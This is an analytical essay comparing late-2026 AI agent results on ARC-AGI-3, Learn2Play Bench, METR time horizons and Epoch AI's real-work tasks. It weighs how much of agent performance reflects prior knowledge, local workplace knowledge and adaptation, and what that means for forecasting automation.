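| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Smaller and cheaper models haven't kept up. In the autumn, Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.8% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 5.8%, while Grok 4.7 reached 10%.

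Prior knowledge seems to have caused some of the spring failures. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reviews 160 recorded attempts by the two models, which had both scored below 0.5%. The models kept mistaking the new games for old ones, such as Tetris, Frogger and Sokoban. GPT-5.5 treated a game about matching keys as Breakout and wasted its moves testing that theory. These mistakes fit Karpathy's suspicion that a model's memory gets in the way of its reasoning.

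Winning a level didn't always help with the next one either. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of one game in 37 moves while acting on the mistaken theory that clicking teleported its character. The second level required pushing shapes into place, but the model kept acting on that theory throughout.

By September, GPT-6 Astra was writing itself notes in a shorthand it had invented, recording where each object was, what each control did and which moves it planned next. In a separate test that let it run code, it wrote a maze solver for one game, then added programs for combat and for predicting where patrols would go. ARC Prize had expected models to make progress but still need many more moves than people.

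### What memory adds

The standard harness may have caused some of the spring failures. It discards a model's private reasoning after every move. The model can leave itself notes in its replies, but the oldest messages disappear once the conversation passes 175,000 characters. OpenAI's researchers found that this made GPT-5.6 Sol work out the game again at every turn. When they let it keep its reasoning and used compaction, which summarizes older history instead of deleting it, its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text.

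ARC Prize now also tests models with a "provider adapter", which switches on these features. This setup raised GPT-6 Astra's score from 62.7% to 99.9% and cut the cost from $26,098 to $18,817. With its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 35.2% in the standard harness and 96.7% with the adapter. Astra should have little private reasoning to preserve at that setting, so much of the gain probably comes from keeping a fuller history of the game.

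The adapter lets the agent remember what it has just found out but contains nothing about the games, so neither side of the dispute has much reason to treat the extra points as contamination. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet draws a similar line. He rules out harnesses that people built for the benchmark but accepts general settings that any customer can use, provided testers report the settings and the cost. His foundation still publishes both scores, because it thinks a future AGI should manage with the standard harness. The adapter score is more relevant to someone who wants to know what an agent can do in practice, because OpenAI uses the same features in its products.

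The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the widely shared comparison of 99.9% for Astra with 7.8% for Sol mixes the two harnesses, which exaggerates the progress between models. With the standard harness for both, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in eight weeks. That is still a very large improvement, and memory features can't explain it.

Harnesses built for these games, however, can bring in the builder's own knowledge. The foundation released a program that scores 100% on the 25 public games by replaying human moves, a working version of Chollet's lookup table. A Duke University harness developed on three public games raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one other game but left it at 0% on another.

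For the same reason, near-perfect results on the public games are weak evidence. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues reran low-scoring games with a second model and kept the better result. NVIDIA (2026) announced that its agent system had raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%, but the 100% was on the public games, which are easier than the hidden games used for the 30%.

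The foundation's own competition is a better test of specialized harnesses, because entrants don't see the final games and must run their agents offline on limited hardware. Faisal reports that the winner, Tufa Labs, scored 72.56%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that reached 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard with a compressed open model on a single graphics card. The agent tests ideas with short bursts of moves and writes confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts to files. Frieder didn't train the model on the test games, although one entry used weights trained by reinforcement learning. Openly available models can evidently adapt to these games too if somebody prepares them for the task, but the official leaderboard tries to exclude such preparation.

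### Fewer moves than people

GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and averaged 51.7% fewer per level. ARC Prize now says that a frontier model usually plays about as efficiently as a person once it understands a game, while brute-force programs still need far more moves than people.

The human figure leaves out everyone who failed to complete the level, which makes it harder for the model to beat. But the way testers were paid favours the model. They received a fee for a 90-minute session and $5 for each game they solved, so they had a reason to hurry but no financial reason to save moves. A person can quickly press a key to see what happens, whereas a model can think at length before every move. Some of Astra's advantage probably reflects this difference in how they play. Astra's 99.9% run cost about $340 per game, compared with about $13, before bonuses,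 for each game a person attempted.

People might have closed some of the gap if they had tried hard to save moves, but that still would not match the foundation's earlier prediction of a large gap in the other direction.

### Could the models have practised?

A model could also do well on ARC-AGI-3 because its developer had trained it on thousands of similar games. The foundation believes that something like this happened with its earlier puzzles, "either incidentally or intentionally". Gemini 3's knowledge of the puzzles' colour code shows that its training data included ARC puzzles, but not how much this raised its score.

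Some later scores fit the same suspicion. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on the older ARC-AGI-2 puzzles and 2.55% on the ARC-AGI-3 games. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% and 5.8%. Heavy practice on puzzles would produce this pattern, but so would a real difference in difficulty, since the puzzles come with worked examples and the games don't.

The designers tried to make practice less useful this time. They kept 110 of the 135 games private and gave them mechanics that barely overlap with those of the public games. This protects against developers who train on the public games, but less so against those who commission a huge variety of new grid games. The official leaderboard is meant to exclude systems specially prepared for the benchmark, but outsiders can't inspect a company's training data. Testing a model through its company's servers also creates a small risk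 of leaking the semi-private games.

There is no public evidence that OpenAI, Google or Anthropic trained on lookalike games, and no good way to rule it out. The three companies reached 97% or more within ten weeks of one another, but that doesn't settle the question, because they could have improved their models' reasoning or targeted the same famous benchmark. A better check is whether the models also do well on unfamiliar games of a different kind.

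### Twenty games with hidden rules

*Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 20 text games whose rules are hidden and often go against common sense. In one, the player gets promoted by stealing a colleague's lunch, not by working hard. In another, the player chooses dishes for a king and has to infer his tastes from what he rejects. The model still has general knowledge about offices and kings, but relying on it is often a mistake.

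The agent plays each game several times in a row and can carry experience from one attempt to the next, without any change to the model's weights. Most games allow five attempts, while the five hardest allow ten and count three times as much. Li and colleagues ran three separate trials of each game and expressed every result as a percentage of a reference score, usually the best possible one. They then calculated two measures of how well the agent played and two of how much it improved:

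- Max is the best score in each trial, averaged over the trials.
- Mean is the average score over all attempts.
- Learning gain is the average of the last few attempts minus the average of the first few (two at each end in the shorter games and three in the longer ones).
- Learning slope is the slope of a straight line fitted through the scores, in points per attempt.

If an agent scored 20, 30, 50, 60 and 70 in a single trial, its Max would be 70, its Mean 46, its learning gain 40 and its learning slope 13. An agent that scored 70 every time would have the same Max and a higher Mean, but no learning gain.

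| Player | Max | Mean | Learning gain | Learning slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best student in each game | 84.3 | 53.5 | 21.6 | 7.33 |
| Claude Opus 5 with Claude Code | 81.8 | 62.3 | 27.1 | 6.59 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with OpenCode | 80.1 | 61.0 | 23.0 | 5.22 |
| GPT-6 Astra with OpenCode | 76.2 | 56.1 | 23.8 | 5.88 |
| Top five students in each game | 75.1 | 47.1 | 17.1 | 4.62 |
| Claude Opus 5 with OpenCode | 74.5 | 53.8 | 21.3 | 5.13 |
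| GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex | 74.3 | 54.8 | 22.2 | 5.66 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max with OpenCode | 72.5 | 51.1 | 25.2 | 6.30 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with OpenCode | 57.0 | 41.1 | 14.5 | 3.71 |
| Claude Opus 5, no memory between attempts | 53.4 | 36.6 | −5.1 | −1.08 |
| All students | 43.6 | 31.2 | 10.4 | 2.72 |
| GPT-5 Mini with OpenCode | 34.0 | 22.3 | 9.2 | 1.83 |

OpenCode, Claude Code and Codex are harnesses for programming agents, software that lets a model keep files and run code. The choice of harness also affects performance here. GPT-5.6 Sol gained 17 points of Max when run in Codex, its own company's harness, instead of OpenCode.

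In these results, GPT-6 Astra's Max was 19 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol's with the same harness. OpenAI's newer model is therefore better at a second kind of unfamiliar game, so its progress on ARC-AGI-3 can't all come from training on coloured grids. But Astra beat Claude Opus 5 by less than two points, although it had scored twice as high as Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness. Astra's lead on ARC-AGI-3 may have come partly from skills specific to grid games. The squared scoring may also have made a modest difference look large.

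The agent with no memory between attempts couldn't improve from one attempt to the next, and its scores drifted down slightly, but it still reached a Max of 53.4. A model could therefore earn more than half of the reference score by working things out within a single attempt. Max and Mean are weak evidence of learning from experience unless the evaluator also reports the gain or the slope.

### Learning the rule or learning the answer

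An agent can improve at a game by memorizing what worked in earlier attempts. To detect this, Li and colleagues used the ten games in which details such as menus, guests or bosses change between attempts while the rules stay the same. They compared the learning slopes in these games with those in a control version where the details stayed the same too.

Claude Sonnet 5's slope fell from 4.90 points per attempt to 2.23 when the details changed, and GPT-5.6 Sol's fell from 3.72 to 1.78. About half of their apparent learning seems to have been memory of particular answers. Claude Opus 5's slope fell much less, from 4.10 to 3.51, and Qwen 3.8 Max learned slightly faster in the changing games. For example, in the transcripts of the game about the king, GPT-5 Mini chose the first dish on the menu at every banquet in three of its five attempts, even though the king sometimes rejected it. Opus 5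 worked out which qualities the king liked and looked for them on each new menu.

Slopes can be misleading, because an agent that starts with a high score has little room to improve. This may be why GPT-5.6 Sol, running in Codex, had a slope of only 2.51 in the control version and 2.71 in the changing one.

Agents also draw conclusions too quickly. In a game about forging gems, one run of Opus 5 tried a single combination of advanced gems, which failed. A method that turns experience into written advice then produced a rule against trying any other combination at that level, including one that would have worked. With another model, Kimi K3, keeping the full record of earlier attempts worked better than every method that condensed them into lessons.

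### Are people still better learners?

Li and colleagues report that the best human players reached higher peak scores than any agent. They recruited 21 to 30 college students for each game, then selected the top one, three and five by peak score (Max). The "best student" in the table can so be a different person in every game, chosen after the scores were in, and some of those scores will have been lucky. The agents' figures are averages over three trials, with no such selection.

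The paper's appendix gives an average Max of 43.6 for all students, below that of every model tested with OpenCode except GPT-5 Mini, and below that of Opus 5 with no memory between attempts. Some students apparently stopped after one attempt, which would have lowered the average, and students couldn't use code as the agents could. Even so, the data don't support the idea that people in general learn these games better than leading agents do. A talented or lucky minority had higher peak scores than the leading agents, but even the best students had a lower Mean.

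People also repeated their previous sequence of moves less often than agents did, and after a bad attempt they set a new personal best 33% of the time, compared with 22% for agents. The human figure is based on only 39 setbacks, and the agents in this comparison used simpler harnesses that scored below OpenCode. This is weak evidence that people explore more, though the idea is plausible.

### Is adaptation still the main limit?

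When the best AI models can remember their earlier actions, they work out unfamiliar short games with fixed rules in fewer moves than most people who complete them. In spring 2026 it was reasonable to call poor adaptation the main limit of AI agents, but that is no longer true of the best models in games of this kind. Poor adaptation may still be the main limit for cheaper models.

*ARC-AGI-3* claims that reasoning models can automate only fields that they already know well and that give exact feedback. The autumn scores are also strong evidence against the first condition, unless the companies trained heavily on similar games. They don't test the second, because every game gives exact feedback when the player completes a level.

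ARC Prize acknowledges that its games are deterministic and closed-ended, and don't represent the complexity of the real world. The same move in the same situation always has the same effect, and the median human attempt lasted 7.4 minutes. The games in Learn2Play Bench are also deterministic. Running a business, even a simulated one, involves random demand, suppliers who lie and mistakes that take weeks to show up. In Fan and colleagues' simulated shops, most models didn't learn to get better prices on repeat orders. The top earner in those shops, GPT-5.6 Sol, is older than the models that mastered ARC-AGI-3, so newer models may do better.

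Faisal reports that the foundation's ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027, will target a different weakness by testing whether models can invent new ideas. That would leave a gap in the evidence, because learning over months from late and unreliable feedback is also a form of adaptation, and we can infer very little about it from a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3.

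## How much of real work can be known in advance?

Most jobs are less familiar to a language model than Pokémon but more familiar than the games in ARC-AGI-3. People do these jobs using public professional knowledge from textbooks, manuals and forum threads, and local knowledge that even a well-trained employee has to learn after starting.

People who want to count prior knowledge as capability often argue that work rewards the knowledge models have memorized. How far this is true depends on how much of the knowledge a job requires is public.

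### One bug, two people

Suppose that a software company's invoices leave out a few hours of usage at the end of each month, but only for some customers. A new hire and a maintainer who has looked after the code for years are equally good programmers, and either could fix the bug. The times below are invented:

| Step | Knowledge it needs | Maintainer | New hire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the code that sets the billing dates | Local | 2 min | 50 min |
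| See that the fault involves time zones | Public | 5 min | 10 min |
| Find out what the company promised customers | Local | 1 min | 60 min |
| Write the fix | Public | 7 min | 10 min |
| Run the company's tests and get approval | Local | 5 min | 50 min |
| Total | | 20 min | 180 min |

The new hire takes nine times as long, and nearly all of the extra time goes on the three local steps.

Some local knowledge is easy for an agent to get. The billing code is private, but an agent with access can search it in seconds. The promise to customers is harder to find if a salesperson made it over the phone and nobody wrote it down. An agent might then apply a textbook fix that ends the month at the same moment for every customer. The new code could pass every test and still break the promise, and the agent would avoid this only if it thought to ask somebody.

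### Whose hours the time horizon counts

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, developed the time horizon, a widely used measure of agents' ability to do professional work. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled about 170 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They paid professionals to attempt most of the tasks and estimated the time themselves for 21 others. A task's length, t, is the geometric mean of the times people took to complete it successfully.

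They then ran each agent about eight times on each task, counted every run as a success or a failure, and fitted this curve:

P(success) = σ(β × (log h − log t))

The logistic function, σ, turns any number into a probability and gives 50% at zero. Fitting determines β, which sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h, the 50% time horizon. When a task's length equals h, the two logarithms cancel, so the predicted success rate is 50%.

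For example, if an agent's 50% horizon is two hours and its 80% horizon is a fifth of that, or 24 minutes, which is a typical ratio in the paper, the curve predicts that it will succeed on 77% of half-hour tasks and 23% of eight-hour tasks. These times are how long the tasks take humans. Agents are usually several times faster when they succeed.

The choice of humans therefore affects the result. The people METR used had about five years of relevant experience on average, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They generally got the same instructions and tools as the agents, and no background on the project. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that would take two hours for a new hire or freelancer, not for someone who already knows the project.

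This method gives full credit for domain knowledge. Some of the shortest tasks test little else. In one, the task is to identify which of four files is a shell script, and a professional needs about three seconds to pick "run.sh". One of the longest tasks is to write code that makes a trading simulator run much faster on a graphics chip. A person who had never programmed might need years to learn to do this, but METR counts it as an eight-hour task because it doesn't include the professional's education in the time. Likewise, it doesn't lower an agent's score for having learned graphics programming from its training data.

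METR's time-horizon method leaves out local knowledge because the tasks are self-contained and nobody attempting them has worked on the projects before. METR gives this as one reason an eight-hour horizon wouldn't mean that AI could automate every job. The time horizon depends on too much prior knowledge for someone who wants to measure adaptation, and too little for an employer hoping to replace a long-serving engineer.

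One of the paper's main authors, writing for METR in January 2026, added that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would finish the tasks faster than the people METR hired. A faster comparison group would shorten the measured length of every task and so reduce every agent's horizon.

### Contractors on METR's own code

Kwa and colleagues also checked how much the comparison group's local knowledge matters. On a small set of issues from METR's own code, which the models had not seen in training, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintain the code.

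The agents did worse than expected based on the maintainers' times, but about as well as expected based on the contractors' times. This suggests that an agent resembles a skilled worker who is new to the workplace.

The formula shows how a time horizon would change if METR used maintainers' times instead. It depends only on the ratio of h to t, so if every task took a tenth as long, the fitted horizon would also be a tenth as long. At the ratios METR found, a two-hour horizon would shrink to between about 7 minutes and 24 minutes. Nobody can correct METR's published figures this way, because most of its tasks have no maintainers. But the calculation is a reason not to assume that an agent with a two-hour horizon can take over two hours of an experienced employee's work.

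Local knowledge may not explain the whole gap. METR's maintainers may be better programmers than its contractors. The contractors also had to spend time learning their way around the code, which they would have spread over many issues if they had stayed. Still, a factor of 5 to 18 is hard to explain by skill alone when the contractors were professionals too. The contractors could fix the issues, so they must have been able to work out much of the missing knowledge from the code, given enough time.

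The amount of context people have can change how fast AI seems to be improving. SWE-bench Verified consists of issues from public open-source projects, and its time estimates assume an engineer who has spent a few hours getting to know the code. Using those estimates, time horizons doubled about every 70 days. On METR's own tasks, they doubled every 143 days for models from 2024. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the SWE-bench Verified estimates are too short for the easiest issues, at least for people new to the code. This would make older models look less capable than they were, and progress look faster.

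### Developers who already knew the code

METR has also studied people who have plenty of local knowledge. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for about five years on average. The developers supplied 246 real tasks, and the researchers decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. The developers took 19% longer with AI, though they had expected it to save them 24% of their time.

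The likely reasons Becker and colleagues listed for the slowdown include the developers' familiarity with the code and the AI tools' lack of undocumented context. A developer who knows where a change belongs, and which odd-looking line must stay as it is, may need longer to explain this to a model and check its work than to make the change alone. But the experiment varied access to AI, not local knowledge, so it can't show how much of the slowdown came from missing context.

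The result is also old. In a follow-up that METR described in February 2026, developers from the first study took an estimated 18% less time with newer AI tools, and new recruits 4% less, although both estimates were consistent with no effect. METR thought the real benefit was probably larger, because some developers had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. The developers presumably still knew things about their projects that no model had read. If the tools now save them time anyway, either the tools have become better at finding context themselves, or missing context matters less when the model makes fewer other mistakes.

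### Epoch AI's attempts to automate itself

Benchmarks with automatic scoring tend to use tidy tasks. The research group Epoch AI instead tried testing agents on its own work. The agents failed all three tasks that researcher Anson Ho gave them in *How close is AI to taking my job?* (February 2026): rebuilding an interactive website for an economic model, writing a newsletter article from supplied data, and copying a finished article onto two publishing platforms.

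Epoch followed this with a larger test in October. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and research design. Each of six models got its own workspace, a Google account and about as much context as a new hire would have. The models had one attempt at each task, with no human help.

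*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how graders scored AI models' work against a list of requirements an employee's work would have to meet. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over to AI. The two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65%. Hong, Burnham and Bye warn that this doesn't mean AI is 65% of the way to doing the job, because the models may have met the easier requirements, and Epoch would have rejected or sent back every output. The leading models did best on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis, while open-weight models struggled even with that.

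Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable basic chart on its first try, so Hong and colleagues dropped basic charts from the test, and Epoch now partly automates making them.

In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported results for newer models. Again, none of the six met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analyzing a data center. This fits METR's finding on its own code, where agents also compared better with a skilled outsider than with the people who do the job every day.

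### Why the models failed

An agent can fail at work because it doesn't know the profession, because it doesn't know the workplace, or because it makes poor use of what it knows. The most likely causes of the failures at Epoch are:

| Failure | Test | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code rebuilt the economic model, but its predictions were far from the original's | February | Unclear; possibly professional knowledge |
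| Claude Opus 4.5's article was stiff, inaccurate and not to Ho's taste | February | Partly local knowledge |
| Fable 5.1 crammed too much information into a graphic, despite having many examples of Epoch's style | October | Judgment |
| GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of its experiment's runs returned no answer, then reported this as a key finding about the models it was testing | October | Judgment |
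| Models reused existing ideas, settled for first attempts and struggled to pick out the main findings | November | Judgment |
| Models preferred their own output to better human work | November | Judgment |

It is hard to find a clear example of missing professional knowledge in this list. Even the faulty economic model may not be one, because Claude Code had access to the paper with the equations and may instead have struggled to get an unstable calculation to run properly. GPT-6 Astra could very probably have explained, if asked, that a model which runs out of tokens can't answer, but it didn't suspect its own settings when more than a fifth of the runs came back empty.

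Missing local knowledge is a better explanation for some of the February failures. Ho thought Claude's prose was a smaller obstacle than its trouble with data analysis and graphs and its lack of context about his writing preferences. He gave it about forty comments over two rounds of feedback. This fixed some problems, such as the lack of graphs, but new ones appeared, and in the end he would rather have started from scratch.

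"Judgment" may be a misleading label for some of the later failures, though. An Epoch designer made a clean, simple version of the graphic that Fable 5.1 had overcrowded. The designer may have better taste, or may just have heard colleagues object to cluttered charts. Fable 5.1 had examples of finished work, but those don't show which drafts an editor rejected or why. People probably also learn by working at Epoch which results will interest its readers.

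A new hire would get this kind of correction in the first few weeks. The October test allowed one attempt and no help, so it compares an agent on its first day with the standard for an established employee. That comparison is right for deciding whether to hand over a task today, but it doesn't measure how quickly an agent would improve if somebody kept correcting it.

### Private code, tax files and freelance projects

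Three commercial or nonprofit benchmarks help to separate these causes, although none of them varied knowledge directly.

Real-SWE tests agents on private code that companies have licensed to its maker, Specific Labs. The agents have to change things like billing and tax calculations while following each company's coding rules. *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) reports that the best combination of model and harness, Fable 5.1 with Claude Code, succeeded in 38.8% of its runs. The models can't have memorized the solutions, so they can evidently do some work in an unfamiliar company by reading what is there. But there are only ten tasks, and without equally difficult tasks in public code for comparison, nobody can tell how many of the failures came from unfamiliarity.

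*DAYJOB* (2026) describes a test of tax work that Surge AI, which sells training data to AI developers, built with 50 simulated clients and 1,789 files. In one case, Anna moved out of her condo in August 2024 and asked whether selling it in October 2026 or January 2027 would be better for tax. To exclude up to $250,000 of profit, a seller must usually have lived in the home for two of the five years before the sale. The agent correctly replied that Anna would qualify on either date. But it didn't mention that she would stop qualifying around the end of August 2027, when she would have lived there for less than two of the previous five years, so delaying the sale past then could be expensive.

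The agent had the public knowledge, since it applied the rule correctly, and the local knowledge, since it had Anna's moving date. A good accountant would have combined the two and warned her about a problem she hadn't asked about.

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on freelance projects in fields including architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. Human judges compare each agent's work with that of a paid professional, and the score is the share of projects on which the agent did at least as well. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best agent scored 2.5% when the benchmark came out, and Fable 5 had reached 15.8% by July 2026. Freelancers can ask the client questions, but they normally don't have years of experience in the client's business either, so a lack of local knowledge probably explains only a small part of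 the gap between agents and professionals. A model can also have read a great deal about animation and still be bad at making it.

### Does work reward what models have memorized?

The claim is most convincing for self-contained tasks in well-documented trades. An agent that has to speed up a program, draw a standard chart or apply a tax rule benefits a lot from what it learned in training, as a human professional would. Ho reports that by February 2026 GPT-5.2 had matched industry experts on GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark of tasks from many occupations. He also notes that the effect on the economy was still small, which he attributes to benchmark tasks having to be clean and closed-ended. Local knowledge matters less in such tasks.

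It is much weaker for work inside an organization. The contractors on METR's code had professional training and still needed at least five times as long as the maintainers. Most of the knowledge that made the maintainers fast was probably not in any public text. Some of the information a job requires doesn't exist until the work begins, such as the result of a pilot experiment or a client's reaction to a first draft. So even an agent that already knows how to run experiments has to notice for itself when one has gone wrong.

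Having the relevant knowledge isn't enough, even when that knowledge is public. In the failures at Epoch and in Anna's case, leading models mostly had the facts they needed but used them badly, so more memorized knowledge probably wouldn't have helped much.

How much local knowledge matters in practice depends on whether agents can learn it on the job. Employers can make this easier by writing more down, and Ho doubts it would be very hard to give a model context about his preferences. Kwa and colleagues chose a one-month horizon as a milestone partly because new hires often start to become productive after about a month. They suggest that an agent able to handle month-long tasks might learn how a company works, as an employee does.

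That is plausible, but METR's tasks can't test it. The METR author who reviewed the method in January noted that all the tasks are self-contained and none involves interacting with a person, whereas most human projects that last for months need collaboration. An agent could work steadily for a month on a clear specification and never find out about a promise somebody made over the phone. The simulated shops give some reason for doubt, since most models there didn't get better prices from suppliers they had already bargained with.

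## Which measure better forecasts autonomous AI?

In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 97.7% on the ARC-AGI-3 games with its provider's memory features, but it didn't meet the employee standard on any of Epoch AI's work tasks. People would expect autonomous AI very soon if they saw only the game scores, but later if they saw only the work results. Choosing between these measures is difficult partly because people use "autonomous AI" to mean several different things.

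Forecasts about documented occupations, such as bookkeeping or web development, depend mainly on deployable competence. The methods are in textbooks and manuals, most problems have come up before, and employers mostly need an agent that handles them correctly. For people, too, job knowledge predicts performance at least as well as general ability does.

An agent's ability to adapt matters more for forecasting how it will do in a job nobody trained it for, or in a familiar job after the law or the software changes. Old knowledge still helps, but some of it will be wrong, and the agent has to find out which parts.

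AI that advances AI research needs both prior knowledge and the ability to learn what isn't already known. Writing code and running experiments are well-documented skills, but the answer to an open question isn't in any text. Choosing which question is worth the computing time also takes judgment, which unfamiliar games and automatically scored tasks both measure badly.

The choice of target tasks can reverse a forecast of which agent will do better. In an invented example, a specialist agent gets 95% of documented tasks right and 40% of undocumented ones, while an adaptable agent gets 85% and 75%.

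| Share of the job that is undocumented | Specialist's success rate | Adaptable agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 89.5% | 84.0% |
| 40% | 73.0% | 81.0% |

The specialist is better when fewer than about 22% of the tasks are undocumented. A test with only documented tasks would favour the specialist for both jobs.

### The coverage argument

*ARC-AGI-3* argues that reasoning models can automate a field only if they know enough about it and the field gives exact feedback. It uses these conditions to predict which fields AI will automate first. Collecting the knowledge and building programs that check answers is expensive, so the paper predicts that companies will start where they can assemble the data, computing power and labour, and where they expect a profit. It describes many scientific fields, such as drug discovery, as highly automatable, but many other uses as still too expensive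 or impractical.

On this view, AI takes over an occupation once someone has paid for training data that covers it. So a forecaster should track where companies are spending on training data, and should test AI's competence in each field separately. A general adaptation score would be little help in predicting when AI will process insurance claims.

Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, similarly thinks that AI's remaining gaps are now in domain know-how, pipelines and experiments, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026). He founded Scale AI, which sells training data, so he has long had a business interest in this view.

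### Patel's objection

Dwarkesh Patel drew a much less optimistic conclusion from the same spending in his December 2025 essay *Thoughts on AI Progress*. AI companies were paying for practice environments where models could rehearse using a web browser or building a financial model in Excel. People can start work without first rehearsing every program they might use. Patel argued that building in these skills is pointless if models will soon learn on the job as people do, and that artificial general intelligence isn't close if they won't.

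One of Patel's examples is a biologist who looks at slides and decides whether a dot is a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher told Patel that a model could easily be trained to do this because it is a standard image-recognition problem. Patel replied that each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and that jobs are full of small tasks like this. Human workers are valuable partly because nobody has to build a training pipeline for each task.

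Suppose that reading slides takes $5,000 of a biologist's time each year, and that training a model on one laboratory's slides costs $50,000. The laboratory would need ten years to recover the cost. If a thousand laboratories prepared their slides in the same way, they could split the cost and pay $50 each. Training can therefore be worth the investment for tasks that many employers share, but it is a poor way to supply local knowledge.

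Some people expect AI companies to avoid this problem by automating AI research first and letting the automated researchers work out how to make models learn like people. Patel finds it very implausible that a system without a child's basic ability to learn would solve a problem that people have failed to solve for decades.

Patel and the ARC-AGI-3 paper agree that models have been gaining skills piece by piece, and both express doubt that this amounts to general intelligence. A forecast of automation depends on how much paid work is too local or too small for anyone to train a model on it.

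### How the two arguments fared in 2026

The coverage argument is well supported in fields where a program can check the answer. Epoch AI found signs that AI progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, which companies had deliberately targeted. It didn't find the same acceleration on WeirdML V2, which tests models on unusual machine-learning problems without external tools. This may be because recent training hadn't focused on that setup, but Epoch AI also had only about a year of earlier data.

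The most impressive example also comes from mathematics. Huxiu reports that Anthropic's mathematicians and Claude published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The coverage argument would predict early success in mathematics, because the field has a huge literature and its proofs can be checked exactly. But *ARC-AGI-3* also said that machines capable of "paradigm-shifting innovation" were well outside our reach, and that claim looks much weaker now.

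The argument's claim that domain knowledge is required has held up less well. The autumn scores on ARC-AGI-3 are evidence against it, unless developers had trained their models on similar games.

Patel's objection is more convincing for slow learning than for fast learning. Agents improved within a few attempts at the games in Learn2Play Bench, but most didn't learn to get better prices during a year in Fan and colleagues' simulated shops.

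He also separates learning on the job too sharply from building skills in beforehand. A company that runs a million copies of a model might train it to use Excel even if every copy could learn Excel on its own, because training once is cheaper than letting every copy make beginners' mistakes. Continued spending on practice environments is therefore only weak evidence that models can't learn on the job.

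### Predicting success from a task's demands

A single score for each model discards a lot of information a forecaster could use. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose 50% time horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Task length alone would predict roughly even odds for all of them.

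Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) introduced ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels", in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* to try to explain such differences. They rate each task on 18 scales, most of which run from 0, for no demand, to 5 or more. Five scales cover knowledge, such as natural science or everyday facts. Others cover abilities such as logical reasoning, attention and judging what one doesn't know. A question about an obscure chemical might rate high on natural science and low on logic, while a puzzle about who sits next to whom would be the reverse.

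The researchers used a language model to rate about 16,000 questions from 20 benchmarks on 18 scales of demand, and compared the ratings with the results of 15 models. A model's ability on a scale is roughly the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time, much as its time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. The researchers then trained a program to predict from a question's ratings whether a particular model would answer it correctly.

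According to Microsoft Research, which took part in the project, these predictions were about 88% accurate for GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, two leading models from 2024. That figure needs a baseline, because always predicting success would be right 80% of the time for a model that answers 80% of questions correctly. A fairer comparison is with other methods that predict from the question's text. ADeLe's predictions were more accurate than theirs, especially on tasks and benchmarks that were new to the program.

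The scales also separate knowledge from reasoning fairly well. Larger models tended to know more, whereas training a model to reason mainly improved its logic, mathematics, abstraction and social inference. A forecaster can therefore expect an extra year of reasoning training to help with some jobs much more than others.

This is the best evidence that measuring knowledge and reasoning separately improves predictions. But the benchmarks are mostly self-contained questions, and the models were old by 2026 standards. We can't assume that the same ratings would predict whether an agent will notice, after three weeks of work, that a supplier is cheating.

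### Do the rankings agree?

If adaptation and documented competence rise together, it matters less which one a forecaster measures. The table compares models on both kinds of test. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks. Its scores come from Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

| Model | ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | ARC-AGI-3, memory features | Learn2Play Bench, Max with OpenCode | Epoch index | Epoch work tasks |
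|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – | 57.0 | 162 | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – | 74.5 | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% | 76.2 | 166 | 65% |
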